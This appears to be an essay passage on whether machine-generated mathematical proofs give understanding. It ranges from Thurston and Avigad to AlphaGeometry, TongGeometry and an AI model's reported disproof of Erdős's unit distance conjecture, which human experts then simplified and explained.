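The best-known defence of understanding is Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). It discusses the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Appel and Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computation, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct, and that people still wanted to understand why the theorem was true. He compares their reaction to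 that of someone who prints out the first 10,000 primes and then realises they didn't really want the list.

Thurston wrote that careful proofs are very important and that formalising mathematics by computer was a worthwhile project, so he wasn't arguing for lower standards. On his view, a correct proof with an unexplained construction is an achievement, but part of the work, explaining the construction, remains.

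Avigad gives an example from algebra. If two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, then so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². To prove this, expand the product and then subtract and add 2abcd:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = a²c² + b²d² + a²d² + b²c²

= (a²c² − 2abcd + b²d²) + (a²d² + 2abcd + b²c²)

= (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone who knows school algebra can check this, but the term 2abcd comes from nowhere, much like an auxiliary point.

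A second proof explains it using Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of a + bi is (a + bi)(a − bi) = a² + b², so sums of two squares are exactly the norms of Gaussian integers. The theorem follows because the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Multiplying a + bi by c + di gives (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, so the two unexplained brackets in the first proof are the real and imaginary parts of this product.

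Avigad also quotes Poincaré, who wrote that most people don't think they have understood a proof while its steps appear "engendered by caprice". It is hard to say what they are missing. Avigad proposes that we think of understanding as a set of abilities, which makes it easier to test, because we can ask what a reader can do after studying the proof. For example, a reader who has learned why E lies on the midline can try the same point in other problems with an incentre and midpoints, but checking every line of the 13-point solution to the 2009 shortlist problem may not help a reader solve anything new.

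These abilities don't have to belong to people, since Avigad wants the theory to cover symbolic algorithms and neural networks too. On that account, a model that reliably proposes useful points has some of the abilities that make up geometrical understanding, even if nobody learns any of them from reading its proofs.

Understanding is a problematic goal partly because it varies so much between readers. Thurston found that he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. His essay responded to Jaffe and Quinn, who had worried about speculation passing for proof. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they reply that Thurston may get all the understanding he needs through informal channels, but that, as a mathematician of extraordinary power, he should be careful about generalising from his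 own experience.

I think this is a good reason not to make understanding a condition for accepting a proof, but it doesn't show that an unexplained step needs no further work. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* argues instead that acceptance should wait for an explanation. Levent Doğan, who criticizes that position, asks why we should expect AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. The essay replies that it makes no such assumption and calls only for the explanation to come before acceptance.

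### Machine proofs as raw material

On a third view, a puzzling machine proof is something for people to work on. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) describes solving a problem as a series of stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then absorb the result into their own work, and eventually it becomes part of the standard theory, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". An auxiliary point whose choice nobody can explain may appear only in the first proof.

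Tao warns that a smoother text doesn't always make this easier. In a proof written by a person, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma often shows where the author struggled, and so where the reader should slow down. AI-written proofs can lack these signs. AlphaGeometry's numbered lists have the same problem, because the template prints trivial and crucial steps the same way.

TongGeometry provides some evidence that people can use what a geometry program produces. Zhang and colleagues submitted ten of its theorems to olympiad organisers, who selected three. All ten need auxiliary points in the program's own proofs. One of the selected problems became the only plane geometry problem in the Beijing section of China's 2024 National High School Mathematics League, a qualifying exam on the way to the national team. The other two reached the shortlist of the 2024 US Ersatz Math Olympiad.

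But the organisers chose problems, and a problem can be good even if the machine's solution isn't. Contestants never see the program's construction and are free to solve the problem without it. The main objection to this view is that human attention is scarce. For example, TongGeometry generated 6.7 billion theorems, and people put ten of them forward. Tao expects a similar difficulty in research, with machines producing proofs faster than people can verify, explain or absorb them.

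There is little evidence so far that students or coaches have learned constructions from these provers. None of the papers presenting the programs reports a case. When Kuzniak and Vivier showed workshop participants AlphaGeometry's solution to a 2015 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, the participants gave up.

General AI models also seem to have had little effect on olympiad contests or preparation for them, according to *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?* by Bradford (2026), a high-school student in New York. The main exception Bradford gives is a take-home contest in Canada, which the organisers discontinued over concerns about cheating. Bradford adds that many students use AI instead of a search engine when they are stuck.

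Bradford describes one case in which a machine's solution could have taught a person something. Bradford had invented a problem and solved it in about forty minutes. GPT-6 then found a much cleaner solution in about three minutes, using a different approach. Bradford doesn't say whether the problem was geometrical or whether the approach was useful again.

### Invented terms outside geometry

Trinh and colleagues argue that other fields also need something like auxiliary points, and give examples from four of them. Problem 2 of the 1964 IMO shows what such a term can look like. It asks for a proof that the sides a, b and c of any triangle satisfy

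a²(b + c − a) + b²(c + a − b) + c²(a + b − c) ≤ 3abc.

Introduce three new numbers x, y and z with a = y + z, b = z + x and c = x + y. After expanding both sides, the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is

x(y − z)² + y(z − x)² + z(x − y)².

In a triangle, x, y and z are positive, so this can't be negative, and the inequality follows. These numbers don't appear in the problem, but they have a geometrical meaning. The incircle touches the two sides that meet at A at a distance x from A, and y and z are the corresponding distances at B and C. Someone who knows this has a reason to try them.

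AlphaGeometry's way of learning such steps doesn't carry over easily to inequalities. It relies on an engine that derives every fact it can about a figure and then stops. With inequalities, an engine could go on forever, because from p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 we can derive p + q ≥ 0, p + 2q ≥ 0, pq ≥ 0 and so on. A generator would have to select which consequences to keep before it could trace any of them back to its premises.

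Geometry provers choose from a short list of familiar constructions. In other fields, the invented object may be unfamiliar, and then the reader has to learn what it is before asking why it is there.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of n points in the plane. A square grid can give many such pairs. Its points are Gaussian integers, and because 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², a step of length √65 can go in 16 different directions. Shrinking a large grid so that √65 becomes 1 gives most points 16 neighbours at distance 1. Using products of more primes like 5 and 13, Erdős obtained about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a positive constant. The exponent slowly approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it does so for every arrangement.

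In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The proof shows that, for some fixed ε > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances. Nine mathematicians then published a shorter version of the proof, with their comments, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

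The proof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems. In the Gaussian integers, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is at distance 1 from zero. In a larger system, one prime can split into many such pairs. The number of ways to choose one factor from each pair grows exponentially with the size, or degree, of the system, and many of these choices lead to new numbers at distance 1 from zero. Other quantities also grow and limit this gain, but a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides systems in which they grow slowly enough. The model therefore kept the primes fixed and let the degree grow.

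The mathematicians then spent much of their effort separating the steps that mattered from those that didn't. The model had made many primes split at once, which required carefully balancing the number of primes against the complexity of the system. After reading the proof, Will Sawin saw that one prime was enough if the argument used high powers of its factors. The published version uses the prime 101, and Alon and colleagues call the original argument "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

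The model also built its number systems in steps of degree 3, although steps of degree 2 are slightly simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues say the reason is unclear. The model's written reasoning mentions possible "nuisances" with degree 2 but doesn't fully explain the choice. The step was correct, but experts couldn't explain why it was taken, even with a record of the model's reasoning. They replaced it, and the rest of the argument still worked.

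They had more success with the main idea. In one of the comments, Timothy Gowers asks how many hints an expert would need to find the proof. His first hint is to look for a counterexample. The next is, in effect, to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a third, which is to let the degree grow while keeping the primes bounded. These three hints probably aren't enough to complete the proof, but Gowers guesses that the full list would be fairly short.

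Gowers suggests measuring difficulty by 2^k + t, where k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time an expert needs to finish the proof. An expert without the hints could try all 2^k possible strings of k bits. The number of bits needed to specify an auxiliary point is likewise a rough measure of how hard it is to find. Picking one point from the earlier list of 1,245 candidates takes about 10 bits, and picking three takes about 31. A familiar point, such as the one opposite A on a circle, should take far fewer bits for an olympiad student, because it would come near the top of any list.

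Sawin also explains why people were unlikely to find the idea. The natural way to generalise the grid is to choose one larger number system and take more and more points from it. Whichever system you choose, this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of growing systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample in systems of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. So the step wasn't unfamiliar to human mathematics. Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious.

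*Beyond the Library* (2026) reports a separate check of the proof, a 14,831-line version in Lean. This version assumes two earlier results, which its developers compared by hand with the original publications. It makes the proof more trustworthy, but readers can't learn from it that one prime would have been enough or why the model worked in steps of degree 3.

Thomas Bloom asks whether people learned anything new about the problem from the proof, and answers with "a moderated yes". The proof shows that number theory is much more useful in discrete geometry than people had suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Others have built on the result. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), for example, tries to improve the explicit exponent, which exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ in the mathematicians' short version.

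This is good evidence that people can extract ideas from a machine's proof, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The problem was famous, the tools were already in the literature, and the proof fitted into a few pages. Victor Wang notes that people might have been less willing to check the details if the proof had been longer. Less famous results get less attention. Tao reports that the main online database of Erdős's problems contains dozens of AI-generated proofs, and that no expert has yet volunteered to check a substantial number of them.
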